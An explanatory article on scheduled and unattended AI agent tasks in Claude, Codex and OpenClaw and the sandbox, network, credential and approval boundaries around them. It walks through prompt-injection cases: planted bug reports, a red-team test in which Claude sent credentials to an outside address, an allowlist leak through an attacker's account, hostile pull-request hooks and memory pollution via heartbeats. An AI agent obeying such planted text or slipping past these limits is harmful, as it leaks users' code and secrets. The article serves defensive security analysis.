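# Scheduled and long-running AI agent tasks in provider clouds and their security boundaries

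## What an unattended agent task is and which boundaries surround it

An unattended agent task is a job that a person describes once, in ordinary language, and an AI agent carries out while nobody watches. The agent may start at a set time or when a colleague proposes a code change, or its user may start it and leave it working for hours. Teams use such tasks to review code, draft weekly reports and prepare briefings from a calendar and an inbox. Some agents run on the user's own computer, while others run in the provider cloud, on machines that belong to the company selling the agent. In both cases the agent can run commands and act through people's accounts, so its owner has to decide beforehand what it may access or change.

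A software team might collect bug reports from customers through a public form. Every night at two, an agent reads the reports submitted since its last run, labels each one, searches the team's code to work out who should own it, and posts a summary in the team's chat channel. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists almost exactly this job in its November 2026 documentation as one use for its cloud scheduled tasks.

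### Agents, chats and scripts

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Simon Willison, a programmer, had earlier collected 211 definitions of the term from people on Twitter. A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, the harness, offers it tools such as a command shell, a browser or an email account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The loop ends when the model reaches the goal or hits a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

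In a chat, a person watches that loop and can answer a question or stop a bad idea, but an unattended run has only the instructions saved earlier. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness for such runs. It uses a nightly digest of bug reports as an example and lists what the operator must set in advance: the tools, the working directory, the number of rounds and the exact form of the last line of output. If the agent meets a refusal or leaves out that last line, the harness reports a failure because nobody is there to ask.

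The Unix program cron has started scripts at set times for decades, and a cron script could sort bugs too: if the title contains "crash", apply the label "crash". Anyone who reads the script knows what it will do tonight, but nobody knows what an agent will do. *Towards an Agent Operating System*, by the IBM researchers Steinder and Franke (2026), points out that the same input gives an agent a range of possible behaviours, and that its actions on outside systems are often irreversible. On Monday the bug sorter might label six reports and stop, and on Tuesday, given similar reports, it might search the version history and run a test.

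A workflow is a middle option worth considering for a job like this one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, separates agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the path and calls the model only at certain points. A workflow could fetch each bug report, have the model pick one label from a list, and apply it. A hostile report could then cause little harm beyond a wrong label. But the workflow wouldn't trace a crash to the person who last changed the faulty module unless somebody had programmed that step. Anthropic advises starting with the simplest design that works, which may mean using no agent at all.

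### What starts a run, and where it happens

A trigger is whatever starts a run. A recurring task starts on a schedule. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that takes the top bug from a tracker every night at 2am, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request (a proposed code change for others to review). An event-triggered task starts when another program calls it or when something happens in a connected service. For example, a monitoring tool might send the text of an alert to the agent, which then looks through recent code changes for the cause. Event triggers can give outsiders some control over the agent. If every new pull request on a public repository starts a run, anyone who opens one decides when the agent works and supplies part of what it reads.

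Long-running tasks differ in duration. They start once and then run for hours, and Steinder and Franke note that nobody knows their length or cost beforehand. The kinds of task overlap, since a nightly job can easily still be running in the morning.

Some agents behave more like an ongoing service. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports experiments with OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own machines. OpenClaw has "heartbeats", which wake the agent at a fixed interval inside its main session, and cron jobs, which can run in separate sessions. Both were buggy during the experiments, and scheduled tasks often failed to run.

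The run also has to happen somewhere:

- On the user's machine, the agent has the user's files and tools within reach. In Anthropic's desktop app such a task fires only while the app is open and the computer awake.
- In the provider cloud, the run goes ahead with the laptop shut. It starts with a fresh copy of the code, and the provider's computers now handle that code and the access that goes with it.
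- On the customer's own servers, the code can stay in-house, and the customer takes on more of the work of building and maintaining the walls.

### Planted instructions and the confused deputy

The bug sorter reads text from strangers and acts with the team's permissions, and this combination is the main security problem with unattended agents. It exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. A bug report could likewise ask the bug sorter to paste the team's passwords into a public comment.

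Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. David C doubts that the same fix will ever work here, because a language model has no separate channel for commands and simply predicts what comes next in a single stream of text. Training makes the attack harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure probably matters more for a nightly task, because a stranger can file another report the next day and nobody is watching the failed attempts.

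Security engineers have long called the underlying problem the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider steers a program with broad rights of its own into misusing them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing records were also stored. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had the right to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

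Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. The remedy was to give the program a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so that the user's request could use only the user's rights. David C thinks this can fix a conventional confused deputy but not a language model, and calls such models "inherently confusable". The remaining option is to limit the damage. One rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling a person's text should have no more rights than that person. Applied strictly, this would stop the bug sorter from opening private code while it reads a stranger's report, so it couldn't find the owner. Most products give up some of the rule's safety to be more useful.

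### The four boundaries

Four boundaries limit what a misled or mistaken agent can do. They concern the computer it runs on, the network it can reach, its access to accounts and services, and the actions that need approval.

The computer boundary covers files and processes. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Without one, an agent on a developer's laptop can typically read whatever the developer can, including SSH keys, the files used to log in to servers. If a planted instruction tells the bug sorter to fetch those keys, it won't find them in a sandbox that holds only a copy of the team's code. The sandbox doesn't keep the code itself from the agent, which needs to read it.

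The network boundary therefore limits which internet hosts the sandbox may contact, usually through an outbound allowlist. If the planted text tells the bug sorter to send the code to a server that isn't on the list, the connection fails. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that neither the network boundary nor the file system boundary works alone. With an open network, a compromised agent can send out any sensitive file it can read, and with an open file system, it can break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

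Anthropic has tested what happens when both are missing. In February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that hid instructions to steal credentials among routine setup steps. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result isn't a general failure rate, but it shows why Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic remain effective when an instruction appears to come from the user.

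An agent restricted to an allowlist of hosts can still leak data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that a planted file containing an attacker's access key could get Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account through a host on the list. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own token, and now describes each allowlist entry as granting every function the host offers. Connectors, the links through which an agent reads and writes in services like Slack or Gmail, can bypass the list. In Anthropic's cloud, as of November 2026, their traffic passes through the company's servers and needs no entry. An allowlist would therefore not stop the bug sorter from pasting private code into a public bug comment.

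Whether it could post that comment depends on the access boundary, which is defined by whose credentials the agent uses and for which services. Programs once asked for a user's password, which gave them full access to the account. The user could withdraw that access only by changing the password, which cut off every other program too. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard that replaces this arrangement. The user approves a request, and the program receives an access token, a string that grants limited rights for a limited time. A photo-printing service, for example, can fetch someone's pictures without learning their password. A second string, the refresh token, lets the program obtain new access tokens as old ones expire, so a nightly agent can keep its access for months after a single approval.

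A program has delegated access when it acts with a particular person's rights. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that each request succeeds only if the person has the necessary right and someone has granted it to the program. A program with permission to read Alice's files still can't open a colleague's private ones. A 2024 version of the same guidance calls delegated access "usually a poor choice" for automation that runs with no user signed in. The alternative is an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent and has its own permissions and log entries. Microsoft sells a system for this called Entra Agent ID. However, Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* warns that a program acting as itself gets "fully unconstrained access" to everything its assigned role covers.

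If the bug sorter uses delegated access, its comments carry the name of the developer who set it up, and it can access only what that developer can. Anthropic's cloud tasks work this way as of November 2026. If the bug sorter has its own account, colleagues can see which comments came from it, and an administrator can switch it off without locking out a developer. But an overly broad role could give it access to every repository in the company.

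Under either arrangement the usual advice is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its job requires. The bug sorter needs to read one repository, set labels and owners, and post in one channel. With only those rights, it can't delete old reports, however persuasively it is told to. Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because it picks its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invite public comment on the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable". By June 2026 the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the replies and was still accepting more.

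Some systems also keep the token away from the agent. A credential proxy is a server outside the sandbox that adds the password or token to the agent's requests as they pass. In Anthropic's description of Claude Code on the web, the proxy first checks details such as which branch of the code the agent is trying to change. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can't steal the token but can still make any request the proxy permits.

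The last boundary is approval, which makes some actions wait until a person agrees. A team might let the bug sorter apply labels freely but hold any email to a customer until someone can approve it in the morning. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this kind of control for steps like sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Approval is awkward in an unattended run because nobody is there to give it. The agent can wait, which may leave the job unfinished all night, or it can treat the lack of a reply as a refusal, or a second model can decide in the person's place.

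Users who are present aren't a dependable check either. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention as they got more prompts. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in its internal use, and Anthropic reasons that a tight enough perimeter lets an agent run without step-by-step approval. On that view, the security of overnight tasks has to depend mostly on the first three boundaries.

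The next day, a person can still read the run log, which records what the agent did. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. A successful attack may leave less evidence. Anthropic warns that when planted text has led an agent to leak data, the log contains only an authorised request that succeeded.

### From coding assistants to always-on agents

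The products grew out of coding tools designed for use with a person present. Claude Code at first let the model read freely but required the user's approval before the model changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and within weeks users were tiring of the requests. According to Willison, OpenAI released a toolkit for building agents in March 2025 and ChatGPT agent, which operates a web browser, that July. In the autumn Anthropic added sandboxing to Claude Code (InfoQ, 2025) and launched a version that runs in Anthropic's cloud.

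Until spring 2026, developers who wanted a nightly run had to maintain their own timers and servers. According to *Claude Code Routines*, Anthropic launched routines on 14 April, which incorporated an earlier scheduling feature and added triggers from other programs and from GitHub, the code-hosting service. Eight days later OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which a team can share and which run on a schedule or answer requests in Slack while their makers are away. OpenAI has since moved them from preview to general availability for business and education customers. Anthropic has renamed routines "scheduled tasks" and, as of November 2026, still labels them a research preview whose behaviour and limits may change.

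## Tasks scheduled on the user's own machine: Claude Desktop, Codex automations and OpenClaw

Developers can also run the bug sorter on a laptop, using the scheduler that several agent apps now include. The app starts the agent in a folder on the laptop, among the developer's own files and logins. Claude Desktop, Codex and OpenClaw differ in what happens when an action needs approval at 2am, and in whether a run starts a new conversation or joins the user's ongoing one.

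### Claude Desktop tasks

As of November 2026, Claude Desktop checks its schedule every minute while the app is open and starts a fresh session for each task that is due. Anthropic adds a fixed delay of a few minutes to each task so that tasks scheduled for the same time, such as 9:00, don't all reach its servers at once. The setup form doesn't accept schedules more frequent than hourly, but users can set shorter intervals by asking Claude in any session, for example to run the test suite every 30 minutes.

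Claude Desktop has a setting that keeps an idle computer awake for scheduled runs, though closing a laptop's lid still puts it to sleep. When the laptop wakes, the app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts a single catch-up run for the most recent one. A nightly bug-sorting task that missed six nights therefore runs only once. If it is instructed to read every report since its last run, it catches up, but if it is instructed to read only the last 24 hours of reports, it misses the older ones. A task scheduled for 9am might also start at 11pm, so Anthropic suggests writing a time limit into the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the review after 5pm.

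Each task has a permission mode, which determines what Claude may do without asking. If the user doesn't change it, runs follow the user's general Claude Code settings, and any "allow" rules in the user's settings file apply too. When Claude needs permission for something else, the run stalls until a person opens the session and answers.

To avoid this, Anthropic recommends running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each permission prompt, so that later runs skip most of the prompts. But the user grants these approvals during one harmless run, and they also apply to a later run in which a stranger's bug report contains a planted instruction. The user can see and revoke the approvals on the task's page. Some tools don't offer "always allow" because their makers have marked them as needing a person, and a run that calls one stalls every time.

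The task's instructions are stored in a plain text file in the user's home folder, and any edit takes effect at the next run. If Claude uses its scheduling tool to change a task's prompt from inside the task, a person has to approve each call. Anthropic describes no such check for edits to the file. Any program that can write to that folder could presumably change what the agent does on its next run, so letting an agent edit the home folder freely would be unwise.

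### The loop command

Claude Code also has a /loop command that repeats a prompt inside an open session. A developer might use it to check every ten minutes whether a build has finished. The shortest interval is one minute. If the developer gives no interval, then after each pass Claude picks a wait of between a minute and an hour and prints its reason.

A loop fires only when Claude is idle. Closing the terminal stops it unless the user has moved the session to the background. A recurring loop deletes itself after seven days, which Anthropic presents as a limit on how long a forgotten loop can run. One session can hold up to 50 scheduled tasks, so many forgotten loops could still run for that week.

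The loop is a prompt in an open session, so the session's permissions presumably govern it. If the user types the command with no prompt, Claude follows a built-in one. It finishes any work left over from the conversation, maintains the current pull request, including review comments and failed tests, and then looks for bugs or code to simplify. It isn't supposed to start anything else, and it may push code or delete things only to continue something the conversation already authorised.

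That is a sensible rule, but the model has to apply it by reading the conversation, and a loop that maintains a pull request keeps adding other people's comments to that conversation. A comment worded to look like earlier permission might well confuse the model. Limits on what the session can do would still hold if the model misapplied the rule.

### Codex automations and their sandbox modes

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Automations*, from May 2026, describes recurring prompts that the desktop app runs in the background while the app is open and the project is on disk. By September OpenAI had renamed them "scheduled tasks" in its developer documentation, although its help pages still called them "automations" in October.

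OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, from June 2026, explains that two settings govern a local run. The sandbox mode, which the operating system enforces, determines what the agent can do. The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask. Automations use the policy "never" wherever the user's organisation allows it, so the agent doesn't ask for approval. An action outside the sandbox fails, and the agent does what it can without it. A Claude Desktop task would typically stall at that point.

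In read-only mode, the agent can read the project and write up what it finds, but attempts to change files, use the network or operate other apps on the computer fail. This is enough for a morning summary of commits already on disk. In workspace-write mode, the agent can also edit files and run commands in the project folder, but attempts to change files elsewhere, use the network or operate other apps still fail. Full-access mode has no sandbox, and the agent can change any of the user's files and use the network without asking. *权限*, OpenAI's September 2026 permissions page, warns that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior".

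The bug sorter couldn't fetch its reports in workspace-write mode, because the network is off. One of OpenAI's own sample automations, a briefing on the last day's commits, has the same problem. It suggests using gh, GitHub's command-line program, to look up the titles of pull requests, which fails without network access.

OpenAI's remedy is a rule that lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox. The rule should be narrow because the gh program normally uses the user's stored login. A rule that covers every gh command would let the agent merge pull requests and close bug reports as well as read titles.

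A user can also turn on network access for the sandbox, which opens it to every host unless the user also turns on a separate feature that restricts traffic to an allowlist. Both are off by default. Without the allowlist, a sandbox with network access can send the project's code anywhere. Web search has its own setting. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages, so newly planted text is less likely to reach it. Full access switches the search to live results.

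Some paths in the project folder stay read-only even in workspace-write mode, including .git, which holds the project's Git history, and .codex, which can hold Codex's own settings. Without that protection, a misled agent could loosen the restrictions on its next run.

Codex also has an automatic reviewer, a second agent that judges requests to leave the sandbox. It looks for credential searches, signs of data theft, lasting damage to security and destructive actions, and it refuses anything it rates as a critical risk. If the reviewer malfunctions, the action doesn't go ahead. But the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. The policy "never" produces no such requests, so an ordinary automation runs without the reviewer and depends entirely on the sandbox. If an administrator forbids "never", the automation falls back on the approval behaviour of the mode the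 user selected. The reviewer could then judge the automation's requests, and without it the run would probably wait for a person.

### Why a separate working copy is safer

In a Git repository, an automation can work either in the project folder or in a worktree, a second working copy that has its own folder but shares the repository's history. If a developer leaves a function half rewritten overnight, an automation running in the project folder may edit the same file, and the developer then has to separate the two sets of changes. Undoing the agent's mistakes could also destroy the unfinished function, which Git hasn't yet recorded. In a worktree, the agent's changes stay separate until somebody reviews them, and the developer can discard them without affecting their own work.

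Claude Desktop offers worktrees too but leaves them off by default, so a task works on the folder as it is, including any unfinished changes. A worktree doesn't limit what the agent can read or send, so it can't replace the sandbox. Frequent tasks also leave many old worktrees for the user to delete. Worktrees aren't available in a project without version control, so the agent edits the only copy.

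The review matters because few people will look at a run that seems uneventful. Codex puts runs with findings in an inbox, and in the May version it automatically archived runs without findings. An agent that followed a planted instruction and then reported nothing would leave no unread message. Codex can export a detailed log of tool calls and approval decisions to a team's own monitoring system, but only if the user or an administrator turns this on.

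### Whether these automations can run in OpenAI's cloud

By autumn 2026 OpenAI could run some scheduled tasks in its cloud, but not those that work in a folder on the user's computer. *Set up scheduled tasks*, an OpenAI walkthrough from August, advises users to choose "Cloud" in the desktop app, "when available", for a task that needs only connected services such as Gmail. A task that needs local files still requires the computer to be on. According to OpenAI's September documentation, tasks created on the web can use uploaded files and connected tools but can't open folders on the user's machine.

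It is less clear whether scheduled coding work can run with the user's computer off. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), posted on OpenAI's forum on 30 September, announced that Codex could keep working in reusable cloud environments with the laptop off. These environments contain the repository and everything needed to run it, so they would suit a nightly job, but the announcement covers only tasks that a person starts. In October, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* still treated Codex automations as a separate feature from ChatGPT's tasks. A team that wants a nightly Codex run on a local project should therefore plan to keep a computer awake.

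Keeping a task local also affects who can start it. ChatGPT tasks that respond to an email, a Slack message or a pull request are unavailable in the desktop app as of September 2026. In Claude Desktop, adding a GitHub trigger turns a task into a cloud task. In both products, local scheduled tasks start at set times or when the user clicks a button. A stranger can still write a bug report that the agent reads during a scheduled run, but can't make the agent run repeatedly.

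### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is closer to a personal assistant than to a coding tool. Its users connect it to their messaging apps and often to an inbox and a calendar. A heartbeat wakes it every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login.

As of October 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes each heartbeat as a full agent turn. The program sends the model a fixed prompt as a user message, and the model can call its tools as usual. The model then either alerts the owner or answers with a code word that the program hides. After a night without alerts, the owner sees nothing in the chat, although the underlying transcript may still contain the heartbeats.

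By default these turns take place in the agent's main session, where the user also talks to it. This is useful because the agent can, for example, recognise a contract that the user mentioned the day before. But whatever the agent reads overnight is also still in the conversation when the user asks it something in the morning. The isolatedSession setting gives each heartbeat a fresh conversation, but it is off by default. OpenClaw recommends it as a way to save money, since it cuts the text the model must process per heartbeat from around 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

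### How background reading gets into memory

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, tested an attack on that shared conversation. In their scenario, the attacker posts a false claim where the agent is likely to see it during a heartbeat, without using prompt injection or giving the agent any instructions. When the user later asks about the subject, the agent repeats the claim as if it were its own knowledge. The user never saw the post and has no particular reason to doubt the answer.

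The researchers set up five OpenClaw agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each had a different personality: bold, cheerful, curious, wise or sceptical. The agents browsed a private replica of Moltbook, a discussion site mostly populated by AI agents, so the false posts never reached anyone else's agent. Three of the nine test cases recommended versions of real software packages with known security holes. Another three promoted a flawed financial service over a safer one, both invented, and the last three cited academic papers that don't exist. An agent counted as misled if it later recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the invented paper as real. Another instance of Haiku 4.5 made these judgments, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

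In the first experiment, the user's question came straight after the heartbeat, in the same conversation. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the post misled the bold agent in 61% of runs and the sceptical one in 17%. The average across the five agents was about 47%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the moderator's status. That helps an attacker, who may not be able to become a moderator but can easily open several accounts to post agreeing comments.

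Giving the agents web search lowered the average only to about 44%. The bold agent did worse on the financial questions with search, going from 67% to 92%. The financial services were fictional, so a search couldn't have found the truth about them, and this part of the test is probably harsher than real life.

The researchers then looked at whether a false claim could outlast the conversation. OpenClaw keeps long-term notes in files that it can use in later sessions. After the heartbeat and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit order to update the memory file. None of the requests mentioned the false post. The researchers then opened a new session and asked the related question. They did this first with agents that had read only the false post, and then with agents that had browsed a growing feed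 in which one post in 20 was false. In the second case OpenClaw also trimmed old material from the conversation, as it normally does. These are the rates without web search:

| What the user asked | Agent saved the claim (one post) | Claim misled the agent later (one post) | Agent saved the claim (1 in 20) | Claim misled the agent later (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
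| To jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| To save what it had learned | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| To save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| To review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

Web search helped more here than in the first experiment. It cut the highest rate of misled answers from 76% to 42% with a single post and from 18% to 11% in the mixed feed.

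The mixed feed is much closer to ordinary use, so its lower figures are the better guide, though they are rough. With five agents and nine cases, each rate appears to rest on 45 runs, so the 18% would be just eight runs. The researchers also always asked about the subject of the false post. A real attacker who knows little about the victim has to guess what the victim will ask, and most guesses will be wrong. But one post may reach thousands of agents, which can make up for the wrong guesses.

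The row of zeros is the most reassuring result, because the agents never saved a false claim unless the user asked them to save something. This may not hold in some configurations, where OpenClaw also saves notes on its own before it condenses a long conversation.

All of this concerns the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February removes uneventful heartbeats from the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the main problem remains because the agent still does its background reading in the user's session. The main session is still the default in OpenClaw's October documentation, which partly supports their argument. However, the standard heartbeat prompt is now narrower and instructs the agent to follow a short checklist and not to revive old tasks from earlier chats. OpenClaw's developers also want users to set up inbox checks as separate jobs. A new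 installation therefore probably reads less outside material than the one in the study.

Two features that the study doesn't cover give that material other ways to persist. The agent can rewrite its own checklist for future heartbeats, and OpenClaw carries some silent results into the user's next turn as hidden context.

Zhang and colleagues suggest isolating heartbeats and recording where each memory came from, but they didn't test either remedy. Starting a fresh conversation for every heartbeat should stop the direct carry-over, but the agent could still write a false claim into its long-term notes if the isolated run can edit those files.

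Claude Desktop tasks and standalone Codex automations already start each run with a clean conversation, which should close the most direct path. Claude's loops don't start clean, and neither do Codex's thread automations, which return to an existing conversation on a schedule and which OpenAI calls "heartbeat-style". Another of OpenAI's sample automations may carry more risk. Every night, Codex reads the past day's session records and improves its own skills, which are saved instructions for later tasks. If a session contained a planted instruction, Codex could copy it into a skill and follow it for weeks. The sample prompt asks for a report of any new skills, but a user who sets this up should also read the changes to existing ones.

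### When a local run is worth it

The best reason to run an agent locally is that what it needs is already on the user's machine. The laptop may hold unfinished code and documents that nobody wants to upload, and may already have a connection to a test server inside the company network. A cloud task can't use these unless somebody copies them or gives it access.

Running a task locally protects privacy less than it may seem to. It doesn't leave a copy of the whole project on the provider's machines, but the model usually runs there, so whatever the agent reads is sent to the provider. OpenClaw can instead use a model on the user's own computer. Its documentation suggests a very small one as a cheap option for heartbeats, though such a model is probably easier to fool.

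But a local agent can often use whatever its owner has logged in to. Codex's default sandbox limits much of that risk by blocking network access, but many useful jobs need the network, and each exception restores some of the agent's access. A more careful setup gives the agent its own user account on the computer, with a copy of one repository and a token that only permits the job at hand. This takes about an hour, which is perhaps why people skip it. The computer going to sleep is a smaller problem, since a late summary seldom hurts anyone. An always-on computer keeps runs punctual, but it also lets a misled agent keep working all night.

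The bug sorter is therefore poorly suited to a developer's laptop. It reads text from strangers every night and needs only a copy of the code from the machine, so running it there exposes the developer's private files and logins for very little gain. A task that summarises the developer's unfinished changes each evening is much better suited, because it needs files that exist nowhere else, can run in read-only mode with the network off, and doesn't have to read anything an outsider wrote.

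## Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks: what a run can reach

When a developer moves the bug sorter from a laptop to Anthropic's cloud, the agent loses access to the laptop's home folder, saved logins and half-finished code. It can then use whatever is selected in the task's setup form, where much is selected by default. A cloud scheduled task consists of a saved prompt, one or more GitHub repositories, a set of connectors and an environment, which is a saved configuration for the machine and its network access.

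The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Automate work with scheduled tasks* labels Claude Code's cloud tasks a research preview, including for Enterprise customers. Cloud tasks that people create in claude.ai chat or Claude Cowork are generally available on Enterprise plans that have turned on a merged version of those two apps. One switch controls both kinds of task, so an administrator can't block the preview without also blocking the generally available tasks.

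### How a run starts

The bug sorter needs only a schedule. As of November 2026, Anthropic rejects schedules that would run a cloud task more than once an hour. A task set for exactly 2:00 can start several minutes late, so one set for a time like 2:07 is more punctual. Custom schedules in cron notation use UTC unless they name another time zone, so a developer in California who enters 2am without a time zone gets a run in the early evening.

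At the April launch, Anthropic capped daily runs at five on the Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise. By November, hourly limits had replaced these caps. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* gives a limit of 30 runs an hour per task and 100 an hour per account for runs that another program starts. The calling program sends a token that can start one particular task but gives no access to the results. Someone who stole the bug sorter's token could start it 30 times an hour and use up its owner's subscription, but couldn't read what it found. The system doesn't detect duplicate requests, so if a monitoring tool resends an alert because the first reply was slow, two agents investigate the same crash.

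GitHub triggers start a separate run for every matching event, and Anthropic drops events beyond an hourly cap. On a public repository, someone who opens many pull requests could use up the cap and cause legitimate ones to be dropped. Filters reduce this risk. In Anthropic's example, a task runs only on pull requests with a certain label, which a maintainer has to add. The agent may still read code written by an outsider, but only once the pull request is labelled.

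### The machine and the copy of the code

Each run gets a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, with about four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk. If the environment has a setup script, for example to install a testing tool, the script runs with administrator rights before Claude starts. Anthropic then saves a snapshot of the disk and starts later runs from it for about a week. The snapshot doesn't include anything Claude installs during a run, so if a planted instruction gets Monday's run to install something malicious, Tuesday's run starts without it.

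The repository, however, remains after the machine is gone. Each run makes a fresh clone of it, normally from the default branch. Besides source code, the clone may contain a file of standing instructions for Claude, saved skills, and hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Anyone who can change the default branch can therefore change how the nightly run behaves. Anthropic's May account of containment describes this kind of persistence as a growing threat, because the agent reloads a planted instruction every time it starts.

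When a pull request triggers the run, the clone normally starts from the pull request's latest commit instead. This suits code review, but it means the files that steer Claude also come from the pull request. A hostile pull request could add a hook, which might run before Claude has read the prompt. Claude Code once had a related flaw on people's own computers, where a hook in a downloaded project could run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed it by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer, but an unattended run has no user to ask. It is unclear whether the cloud service treats hooks from strangers' pull requests differently. A label filter is a sensible precaution either way. The hook would run inside the virtual machine, so it could use only the network and accounts that the run already has.

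### Which text counts as an instruction

During a run, Claude reads the saved prompt, any text that came with the trigger, and whatever it opens along the way. Anthropic has Claude treat the saved prompt as its assignment rather than as untrusted text. But the trigger shows only that an authorised session on the owner's account stored the prompt earlier, so the prompt can't count as approval for anything Claude does during the run. Suppose the developer wrote "I approve any deletions you think necessary" weeks before a stranger filed tonight's bug report. Claude shouldn't treat that as approval of a specific list of deletions, because the developer hasn't seen the list and nobody had proposed it when the prompt was written.

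A program that starts a run can send up to 65,536 characters of text, such as an alert. Anthropic puts this text in a block marked as untrusted, and Claude should ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt permits them. Anthropic's July documentation did not mention this label and described the text only as passing to the task alongside its prompt. In an older task whose prompt never mentions the text, Claude may now treat it as background and not act on the alert.

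A prompt that tells Claude to "do what the block says" lets anyone who obtains the token direct the run. "Investigate the alert described in the block" is safer because it makes the text something for Claude to examine, but Claude still has to notice when a line in the alert contains instructions rather than a description of a crash. The label makes Claude more likely to notice, but it doesn't prevent a misled Claude from acting, as a blocked network connection would.

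Claude fetches the bug reports during the run instead of receiving them with the trigger, so the new label doesn't cover the riskiest text in the bug-sorting task. Anthropic writes that fetched content "keeps its normal handling", which presumably means that Claude treats it as information, not instructions. Anthropic has also disabled the /schedule command inside cloud sessions, which removes one way for Claude, if misled during a run, to rewrite its own prompt for the following night.

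### The allowlist and the traffic that avoids it

An environment's network access is set to None, Limited or Full. A new environment starts at Limited with the "Allow package managers" option switched on, which allows access to a default list of more than 100 entries. These are mostly sites that programmers download software from, such as Docker Hub, along with the big cloud providers. Claude's requests to hosts that aren't on the list fail with an error that gives the reason.

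Some allowlist entries are very broad. Anthropic's November version includes every address under amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, and every address in Cloudflare's storage service. Anyone can rent storage from these companies, so an attacker could write a bug report that asks the agent to upload the code to the attacker's own Amazon storage, and the allowlist would permit the connection. The Cowork leak worked the same way, through a permitted host on which the attacker also had an account. All outbound internet traffic also passes through a security proxy meant to protect against malicious requests, but an upload to Amazon looks much like ordinary work, so it would be unwise to count on the proxy to catch it.

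Some traffic doesn't go through the list at all:

- Connector traffic, such as Claude's posts to Slack, travels through Anthropic's servers.
- GitHub traffic goes through a proxy of its own at every network level.
- If the environment holds a network secret for a service, its runs can reach that service's host whatever the level.
- Claude Code has to communicate with Anthropic's API. Even with network access off, Anthropic warns, this connection may allow data to leave the machine. Anthropic closed the Cowork leak with a filter on that connection, and it is unclear whether cloud sessions have the same filter.

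Connectors are the exception that people are most likely to overlook. If the Gmail connector is on, Claude could still send email even when the developer has set the network to None. Connectors can also bring planted text into the model's context. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README file.

The allowlist still blocks uploads to an attacker's own server and stops malicious code in a downloaded package from contacting most of the internet. A team that doesn't need the default list can switch it off and enter only its own hosts. In an environment that Anthropic hosts, the change reaches running sessions within about a minute, which helps if somebody notices a bad run in progress.

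### The GitHub proxy

Claude needs GitHub access to clone the repository and push changes. The developer's GitHub token would be valuable to an attacker, so Anthropic keeps it encrypted on its own servers. The virtual machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session. The git program includes this credential in each request. The proxy checks the credential, replaces it with the developer's token and forwards the request to GitHub.

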